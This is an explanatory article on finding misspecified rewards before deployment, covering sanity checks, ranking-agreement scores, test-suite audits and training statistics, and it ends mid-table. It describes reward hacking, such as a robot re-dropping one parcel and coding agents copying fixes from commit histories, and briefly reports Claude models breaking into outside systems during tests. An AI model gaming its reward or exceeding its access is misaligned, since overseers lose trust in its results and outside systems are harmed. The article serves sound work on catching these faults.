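# Finding misspecified reward functions by human review of agent behaviour before deployment

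## What a misspecified reward is and how people look for one

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment (such as a simulated warehouse, a video game or a code repository), receives numerical scores for its actions, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. The designer supplies the scoring rule but doesn't tell the agent which actions to take. Much of the work is finding a rule that leads the agent to behave as the designer intended.

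The agent's *policy* is the trained rule by which it chooses its actions. Each run leaves a *trajectory*, also called a rollout: the record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it got. The *reward function* gives the number for each step or each finished run, and the sum of these numbers over one trajectory is the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a trajectory τ as

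$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step t, $a_t$ the action the agent took there and $s_{t+1}$ the state that followed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. (Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight, which changes the sums but not the idea.)

Designers usually keep a second number, the *task metric*, which measures whether the agent did the intended task and is not used in training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for designing rewards, illustrates the difference with a robot arm that has to lift a cube. The reward is the sum of three components, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it up. The task metric is the share of runs in which the arm held the cube at the target height for two seconds.

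People sometimes train directly on the task metric, but a robot arm that moves at random almost never holds a cube for two seconds. Nearly every early run would score zero, so the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore reward intermediate steps, and any of these rewards may encourage the wrong behaviour.

### A wrong ordering of behaviours

A reward function puts trajectories in an order, from low return to high. The designer has an order too, though mostly an unwritten one. A *misspecified reward* ranks some unwanted behaviour above the behaviour its designer intended. Knox and colleagues turn this into a test. If ≺ means "people prefer it less", then for any two trajectories a sound reward should satisfy

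$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

A reward function is flawed if it ranks even one pair of trajectories differently from the way people do. How serious the flaw is depends on how strongly people prefer one trajectory to the other.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets +10 each time it sets a parcel down in the dispatch bay and −0.1 for every second of a 600-second run. A robot that brings a new parcel every 30 seconds delivers 20 and ends with a return of 200 − 60 = 140. Another robot brings one parcel after 30 seconds, then lifts it and sets it down again every 5 seconds until the run ends. It makes 115 drops and ends with a return of 1,150 − 60 = 1,090.

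| Behaviour over 600 seconds | Drops in the bay | Return | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | −60 | 0 |
| Delivers a parcel every 30 seconds | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| Delivers 15, then re-drops the last one every 5 seconds | 45 | 390 | 15 |
| Delivers one, then re-drops it every 5 seconds | 115 | 1,090 | 1 |

The reward ranks some of these pairs correctly, so a designer who compared only working with standing still would have found nothing wrong. But re-dropping earns 10 every 5 seconds, while honest delivery earns 10 every 30, so a training algorithm that finds this behaviour is likely to reinforce it. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward instead of doing the task. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when it is correctly optimising a flawed function.

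The ordering test also distinguishes a bad reward from poor learning. A robot that keeps bumping into the shelves and delivers three parcels scores −30, well below 140. The reward ranks the two behaviours correctly, so the problem is that training has not gone far enough.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, by comparison with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true one in the situations the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward makes the agent score lower on the true reward than the base policy does. This helps to explain why faults survive inspection. As long as a robot just delivers, every drop is a new parcel and the two rewards agree perfectly. They differ only where training has led the robot to behaviour nobody had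 examined. The definition is also more lenient than the ordering test. If the base robot delivers 12 parcels, a robot that delivers 15 and then repeatedly picks up and drops the last one is not reward hacking, even though the written reward ranks it above a robot that delivers all 20.

All of this supposes a "true reward", which is rarely written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written function as a proxy, and as evidence about what a fallible designer wanted. It proposes that a robot work out which true rewards are compatible with that evidence and avoid situations to which those rewards assign widely different values. Human review addresses the same gap between the written and true reward by having someone who knows the task's purpose examine the behaviour the written reward produced.

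### The design loop

Reviewing behaviour is one step in a cycle. A designer proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, evaluates what the policy does, revises the reward and starts again. Knox and colleagues found that designers mostly run this cycle by hand, through trial and error. In the parcel example, the designer might revise the reward to give credit only the first time each parcel reaches the bay. Delivering parcels as intended still returns 140, but the return for re-dropping one parcel all day falls to −50.

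The problem that the cycle tries to solve has a compact statement, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces to Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009:

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure that turns a reward into a trained policy in environment M, and F is the task metric. We take an expectation because two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies. *MLREF* (2026), which has language models write and reuse pieces of reward code, states the same thing in two steps, first training a policy on each R and then choosing the R whose policy scores highest on F.

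Because F applies to the policy, not to the reward itself, judging a candidate reward properly requires a whole training run. The result also depends on the learner. A weak algorithm or a short run may never discover that a delivered parcel can be picked up and put down again. The first parcel reward then yields 20 deliveries and looks excellent, even though it fails with longer training.

Software now runs much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, on a simulated button-pressing task. The model wrote eight reward functions, which all passed an initial check for errors, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of runs and the worst in none, though all eight rewards came from the same task description. Eureka kept the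 best reward, gave the model figures on how each component had changed during training, and asked for a revision.

People write the task description and choose F, and the formula takes both as given. If F in the warehouse counted drops instead of distinct parcels, an automatic search would select the re-dropping robot and count it as a success. People can also judge the resulting policies. In Text2Reward, another system in which a language model designs the reward, a person can write a critique of the behaviour for the next revision. In REvolve, people choose which of two behaviours they prefer. A project on the racing game Gran Turismo had a vision-language model compare the candidates and collected human feedback only on the winning candidate. There is less agreement on what a person should look for at this point. Knox and colleagues describe the common practice as judging trained policies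 subjectively and reflecting on how the reward might have encouraged whatever looks wrong, and note that nobody had distilled it into a specific process.

### Rewards for language-model agents

For simulated robots and games, the reward is typically a short piece of code that computes a weighted sum of components, like the one for the cube. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) discusses these composed rewards alongside rewards learned from demonstrations, people's preferences or language. Language-model agents, which write code, search the web and operate software through text commands, use both kinds of reward, along with some forms specific to them.

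In programming tasks, the reward is usually based on a test suite. The agent submits a code change and earns the reward if the tests pass. The reward ranks behaviour wrongly when the tests accept a bad change, because a shortcut that always passes then earns more reward than honest work that passes some of the time. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug repairs. The tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and the share rose to 57.8% with a stronger attacker. Agents don't necessarily exploit such weaknesses during training, so Rajan also examined 873 training trajectories behind an open coding agent. He estimated that 6.9% were wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded, with the estimate ranging from 6.4% to 10.5% depending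 on which model did the final review.

Tests can't grade a market analysis or a slide deck, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a model judge score the result. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes rubrics made of yes-or-no items. Code checks the definite ones, such as a value in a database or the format of a file, and a language model decides the open-ended ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge supplied the whole reward for 50 training steps, on 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, for only about 12 dollars. The mean score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. A judge can also work without a rubric, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the judge's criteria then stay implicit, so a reviewer has no list to compare with what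 the designer wanted.

A third kind is the learned reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, fits scores r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Such a reward is built from rankings of sampled answers, and those rankings only cover answers like the ones in the sample. Training pushes the policy towards answers nobody compared, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are brittle proxies for the quality of the resulting policy.

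Reviewers watch video of a robot, but for a language-model agent they read a *transcript*, which is the trajectory as text: prompts, reasoning where the developer can see it, and tool calls with their outputs. Judging a coding run takes more than the conversation. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi gives the reviewer, which is itself a model, the problem statement, tests and reference fix for each task, along with the submitted patch, test output and full log for each attempt. Trajectories vary enormously in length. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed trajectories that averaged about 26 utterances. Anthropic assessed runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and each of those runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

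### When the looking happens

People can review a reward function on three occasions before deployment, the first of which is before a long training run starts. The cost of training is reason enough to look then. Xiaomi puts the reinforcement learning for the larger *MiMo-V2.6* model at 2.6 million dollars. Designers can compare returns on paper, as with the parcel robot, or inspect the environments in which the agent will practise. Before collecting any trajectories, *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, removes files and version history that could reveal existing solutions.

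Inspection in advance can't anticipate everything a trained policy will try, so developers keep checking during the run. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited their environments before launch but wrote afterwards that the real test came in training. They ran a new audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, and merged 305 fixes during the run. At that volume, software reviews the sessions first and people check what it flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all environments before and during training, with a person adjudicating each flag. In February 2026, after seeing signs of reward hacking in one run, the company went back three days and resumed from an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy. Two months later it froze changes to its training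 environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each fixed environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another run.

The last occasion, and the weakest to rely on, falls between the end of training and release, when reviewers examine the finished policy. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing did not warn of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. A faulty reward is only one suspected contributor to the break-ins, and the company found no single root cause. They also happened during evaluations of the kind it regularly runs before release, in a misconfigured test environment that had left the models connected to the internet. An agent with a network connection can do damage while it is still under review, unlike a simulated parcel robot whose designer is watching videos of it.

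## Checking the reward function before training

A reviewer can find some faults in a reward function before any agent has trained on it. The reviewer needs only the function and some examples of behaviour, which they can invent, record from people or take from older agents. They then calculate the return for each example and check whether better behaviour gets a higher return.

### Eight sanity checks

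Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for reward functions, most of which can be done before training. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a reason to investigate further. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and tried to reconstruct the full reward function for ten of them, mostly by corresponding with the papers' authors.

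| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for results | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the reward ranks it lower | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
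| 4. Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour earns extra return | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | No component measures an outcome people care about | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two components measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
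| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

*Reward shaping* supplements the reward for completing a task with rewards or penalties that hint at how to do it. In various papers, the reward function gave the car a bonus for keeping to the lane centre, steering straight or overtaking, and in one it penalised lane changes. These hints are reasonable in most traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a driver who is swerving beside it.

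Some kinds of shaping are provably harmless. The best known, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds to each step's reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a designer pays the parcel robot +1 for each metre it moves towards the dispatch bay and nothing for moving away. The robot can then earn without limit by driving back and forth. If Φ is minus the distance to the bay and γ is 1, each metre back costs 1, so driving in a loop earns nothing. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Most also judged their policies by some measure other than return, which makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because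 it had learned badly or because crashing paid.

The second check is the ordering test described earlier. Knox and colleagues applied it to two imaginary cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine papers, and in seven the crash had the higher return. It's easy to write such a reward by accident. If a full trip adds 100 for progress and a collision subtracts 10, the car that crashes halfway ends with 50 − 10 = 40, and the parked car with 0.

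The loophole check normally starts from something a trained policy has done, but a reviewer can run the same calculation on an imagined fault. The reviewer takes a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the trajectory with the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. The only example in the driving papers was a racing car that kept to the centre of the track, as its reward function encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed more blatant loopholes.

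If a reward function omits an attribute such as passenger comfort and rewards a car only for progress, the car has no incentive to brake gently. If attributes are redundant, the car might be penalised twice for the same dent, once as a collision and again as a repair bill. A component can also measure the wrong thing. If progress is measured as the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

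Trial-and-error design counts only as a warning because it may produce a good reward, but it may also fit the reward to one learning algorithm. The last check is needed because a reviewer can't calculate a return without knowing the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run. The parcel robot loses 0.1 every second, so standing still for 600 seconds gives a return of −60. If a collision ended the run, a robot that hit a shelf in the first second would get a return of about −0.1, well above that of the robot that stood still.

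### How much risk a reward accepts

The two driving rewards that passed the second check failed the third, which asks how likely a crash must be before the reward favours staying parked. At the *indifference point*, setting out and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the chance of a crash, this happens when

$$(1-p)\,G(\text{success}) + p\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{idle})$$

and therefore

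$$p = \frac{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{idle})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

If the collision penalty in the last example is raised from 10 to 60, crashing halfway returns 50 − 60 = −10. This is below the 0 for staying parked, so the reward passes the second check. But its indifference point is (100 − 0) / (100 + 10), or about 0.91, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked until the chance of a crash exceeds about 91%.

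Knox and colleagues convert this probability into kilometres per collision, which is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point there are (1 − p)/p successful trips for every crash, and each crash adds half a trip, so the distance is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of the route}$$

For a route of 10 km, the example reward would tolerate a collision every 6 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted estimates for American drivers aged 50–60, who go furthest between collisions, and for those aged 16–17, who go the shortest distance. They added a rough estimate for a drunk driver of 16 or 17, whose risk they put at 37 times the sober figure. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video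 game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to real-world standards.)

A designer could raise the collision penalty, but for the example reward to require 100,000 km between collisions on the same 10 km route, a crash would need a return of about −1,000,000. An agent that is still learning crashes often, so with a penalty that large it may correctly learn not to drive at all and never get any practice. Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. A designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, as long as the designer treats the low weight as temporary shaping. One way to choose the true value is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6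 million in 2020.

### Scoring a reward against a human ranking

These checks compare two or three trajectories at a time and give a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a score for a whole set, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person who knows the task ranks the trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

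$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's. The score is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The four parcel robots from the previous section make six pairs. Suppose a reviewer ranks the robots by parcels delivered. This ranking and the original reward both place the idle robot last, so they agree on the three pairs that include it (P = 3). They rank the three working robots in opposite orders, so they disagree on the other three pairs (Q = 3), and the coefficient is 0. If the reward gives credit only the first time each parcel reaches the bay, the two rankings match and the coefficient rises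 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank gambles. In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The disagreement is again about the indifference point, since under this reward driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the crash risk is below one in six. Because the coefficient weights all pairs equally, a fairly high score can hide a single disagreement that would get people killed.

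The coefficient depends on which trajectories are in the set. If none of the parcel robots had re-dropped anything, the faulty reward would have scored a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues suggest mixing clearly different kinds of behaviour, which they got from agents partly trained on various other rewards. Recordings of people doing the task would also work. The set can be small, at least in a simple world. In a small grid game, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The trajectories' starting states should come from the same distribution, because otherwise the coefficient can change when a designer adds the harmless kind of shaping described above.

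They tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the same grid game. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid looking for food and water, can't eat while thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Each participant studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert but really computed from the task metric, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric. Everyone worked under three conditions:

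| What participants saw | Share of correct choices | Reported workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| The same, with the coefficient for each | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot comparing the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

When they had only the reward functions to look at, 55% of these practitioners did no better than chance. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Spending longer didn't reliably help, although three people chose correctly every time without the coefficient. Participants tended to finish sooner with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

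Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a craft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants watched 15. Five participants saw the return their weights gave each trajectory, so they could check every pair themselves. The other six also saw the coefficient, which was updated each time they changed the weights.

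Agents trained on the final rewards of the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the control group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The control group's figures would be the same if agents trained on one participant's reward had landed every time and those trained on the other four participants' rewards had never landed. The result is encouraging, but the groups were too small for it to be conclusive. Both groups also had to do a lot of work, adjusting the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

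Muslimani and colleagues therefore replaced the count of pairs with a smooth approximation and used software to fit the weights directly to the 148 judgements. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's own hand-written reward. A reward that agreed with a person's comparisons therefore did not necessarily train agents well.

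### Predicting behaviour from a stated reward

People with no background in the field can often tell what behaviour a reward function will produce. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase, and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack and a self-driving car. Participants chose correctly in 41 of 45 cases (91%), while guessing would have given 15 on average. When they saw a list of goals instead of scores, they got 42 right.

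Another 15 people did the reverse, watching a behaviour and writing a reward meant to produce it. Only 47% of their rewards worked. When five new people repeated the task with videos that pointed out which facts had become false along the way, 67% of the rewards worked.

The right answer in the first result was always one of the three videos, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer can find a loophole by reading the reward alone. Someone reading the parcel robot's reward has no video of re-dropping to pick out. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, partly because nothing in their tasks happened by chance and participants could list every relevant fact. The practitioners in the grid game had to deal with an agent that became thirsty at random and decide which of two rewards would train better. Reading a reward seems to work best when someone has already suggested what might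 go wrong.

### Rewards learned from data

The checks above assume that the reward function is a formula a reviewer can read. A learned reward model is a neural network with no separate components, but a reviewer can still feed it trajectories and compare the returns with a human ranking. Researchers also use *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the network's output.

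In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried two ways of mapping which parts of an image affect the reward a network assigns. One calculates how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. The other blurs one region of the image at a time and records how the reward changes. A reviewer can use either map to guess what the network has learned, then test the guess with *counterfactual inputs*, which are handmade images that may never occur in the real task.

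In one experiment by Michaud and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal block, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. A network was given pictures of the grid from before and after each move and trained to predict the correct reward, which was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. A saliency map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, even though the earlier picture is needed to tell where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the output depended only on whether a goal was visible after the move. When they removed the goal, the network returned nearly 1. When they added a second goal, it returned nearly 0 even though the agent had just reached the first, and with many goals it returned a large negative number.

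They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied on the score display. In Breakout, another Atari game, it relied on the ball instead, probably because the score appears one step too late to be useful. The conditions were favourable because the networks had learned from correct rewards rather than people's noisy judgements.

Both faults did less damage than one might expect. Agents trained on the goal-block reward performed almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a grid with two goals. The goal-block agents would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goals vanish, because they would seek it out. An attribution shows a reviewer that the reward function's output will change, but not whether the policy will. For example, doubling every reward changes all the outputs but not the best policy, and swapping the values of the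 two best states may ruin the policy while barely changing the outputs. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods flag many differences that don't matter. They also warn that engineers could get "a false sense of security", because the methods can miss faults.

Attributions can also serve as a formal test. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a self-driving car that has learned its reward from ranked drives. In all the relevant drives, the driver stopped for a person walking two dogs. No drive included a dog on its own, so the data are consistent with a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for anything in the road. A human tester asks the system to explain its reward for the scene with the person and the dogs. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*,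 by the same researchers, the example answer gives 0.5 of the credit to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, although the tester has only looked at a familiar scene.

If the tester rejects the explanation, the system offers a second one, based on another reward that fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The system then rules out rewards whose explanations look more like the one not picked, and repeats the test. In theory each choice halves the range of possible rewards, on average, so seven choices would eliminate 99% of it. This assumes the explanations are random, which Mahmud and colleagues admit may not be true. In practice they used 64 ranked pairs for simple weighted-sum rewards and 256 for neural networks.

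The method made the learned rewards more accurate in five small simulated tasks, in cases where adding more drives or games to the data had stopped helping. But the form of the explanation mattered a great deal. In the dog example, the best possible policy scored −2.00, a policy trained with signed attributions −2.01, one trained without explanations −4.19, and one trained with saliency maps −15.6. Saliency maps show how strongly a feature matters but not in which direction, so the tester could see that dogs were important but not whether the car gained or lost by stopping for them. Mahmud and colleagues report no trials with human testers, and their theory assumes that every ranking is correct, so it is not yet known how well people would do as testers.

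### Test suites as graders

For coding agents, reviewers should inspect the test suite. The largest published audits cover benchmarks, which developers use to measure models, but the same kind of test also serves as a training reward.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This means that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce the original human fix for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training.

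OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's analysis pipeline examined the models' attempts, the information attached to each task and the records of failed runs, and flagged likely faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

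Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, in the previous section, looked for the opposite fault and found tests that accepted wrong patches. The way OpenAI chose its 138 tasks would have missed many of these, because a task whose tests accept almost anything is one that models tend to pass. A thorough check has to look for both faults. Before training starts, a reviewer can give the grader the reference fix, a correct fix written in a different way and a plausible wrong one, and see which of them earn the reward. This is the same ordering test that Knox and colleagues apply to driving, with patches in place of trajectories. (If a model judge does the grading, the reviewer can compare its verdicts on the same patches.)

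If nobody could honestly pass a broken task, an honest model could also pass at most 70% of SWE-bench Pro, since 30% of its tasks are broken. The best model passed 80.3%, so at least a tenth of the tasks were both broken and passed. Some of these may have had tests that were too lax, and models may have remembered or guessed what other tests required. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If a task's tests rejected an agent's correct fix but accepted a copied solution, training would reward only the copy, and the agent would learn to look in the commit history first.

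## Reading the statistics of a training run

Training produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so a reviewer usually starts with plots of training statistics. The most prominent is average return, which rises both when the agent learns the task and when it learns to exploit the reward. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs other statistics, which someone must choose to record, preferably before the run starts.

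### The parcel robot's log

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot saves four checkpoints and logs a typical 600-second run from each.

| Checkpoint | Return | Reward from drops | Time penalty | Drops | Distinct parcels | Drops per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | 30 | −60 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 140 | 200 | −60 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 390 | 450 | −60 | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,090 | 1,150 | −60 | 115 | 1 | 115 |

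The number of distinct parcels, the task metric here, falls from 20 to 1 between checkpoints 2 and 4. The return still rises at every checkpoint and ends at nearly eight times its value at checkpoint 2, so the run looks successful judged by the return alone.

Splitting the return into its components shows that the whole gain came from drops, since the time penalty never changes. That doesn't prove a fault, because the drop component also rose between checkpoints 1 and 2, when the robot was learning to do its job. The last column, drops per parcel, is stronger evidence. It stays at 1 as long as every drop is a delivery, then climbs to 3 and 115. Even without a count of parcels, the designer might have wondered about the pace, since 115 drops in 600 seconds is one every 5.2 seconds and a real delivery takes 30.

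Counting distinct parcels only requires the simulator to number each parcel. The difficulty is thinking to count them, and a designer who had thought of that might already have written a better reward.

### What each number can show

The same approach works for other agents, although every warning sign can also have an innocent cause.

| Statistic | Pattern worth investigating | Another possible cause |
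|---|---|---|
| Return and task metric | Return rises while the metric falls | Training and evaluation present the task differently |
| Reward components | One component supplies nearly all the gain | The agent learned that part of the task first |
| Episode length | Runs end almost at once, or always hit the limit | The agent got faster, or the tasks got harder |
| Action frequencies | A short loop of actions crowds out the rest | The task really is repetitive |
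| Tool calls | Calls multiply but correct answers don't | A tool is failing and the agent keeps retrying |
| Run time | A test suite finishes much sooner than it used to | The machine is faster, or it stored earlier results |
| Spread across seeds | One training run earns far more than the others | That run simply learned better |

Some of these other causes are easy to mistake for a bad reward. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) describes a failure in which reward rises but evaluation scores fall because training and evaluation format the prompt differently. The sign of this is that many outputs are malformed in evaluation and none are in training. In another failure, answers keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat. Verma traces this to the learning algorithm, which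 averaged its updates over tokens in a way that favoured long correct answers, so rewriting the reward to stop it favouring length would not have helped.

Component logs need some care too, because a component's weight in the formula doesn't tell a reviewer how strongly it influences learning. Language-model trainers commonly sample a group of attempts at the same task and give attempt i an *advantage*:

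$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose an agent gives four wrong answers to a question, each worth 0 for correctness. Three earn a bonus of 0.1 for citing sources and the fourth earns 0.3. The fourth attempt's advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. If the bonuses were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. So the agent learns to cite sources even though all four answers are wrong, and even if the designer meant the bonus to matter little. Some variants of the algorithm drop the division or skip groups in which every answer is wrong. A component that never varies, like the parcel robot's time penalty, doesn't affect which attempts training favours. Verma therefore advises checking what each component contributes as well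 as its coefficient.

The last row of the table concerns *seeds*, the random numbers that start a training run. If four out of five parcel robots trained with different seeds learn to deliver honestly and the fifth learns to re-drop, the average return is 330, which is not representative of any of them. A researcher comparing algorithms might discard the fifth run as an outlier, but for someone looking for faults in the reward, it is the most informative of the five. Five runs may not be enough, because if each has a one-in-five chance of finding the loophole, all five will miss it about a third of the time.

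Seeds also matter when the change in the task metric is small. To detect a difference Δ between two rewards, with a standard deviation σ between seeds, the number of runs needed for each reward is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where the two z values add up to 2.8 for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Verma uses a σ of 5 percentage points, which gives 16 runs per reward for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. Hardly anyone trains that many language models to check a reward. A fall from 20 parcels to 1 needs no such calculation.

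### Capable agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether return and the task metric diverge as agents become more capable. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each they also wrote a "true" reward, which served as the task metric. They then trained networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

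| Task | Fault in the reward | Task metric fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Used average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gave too little weight to health | No | No |
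| COVID | Ignored political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
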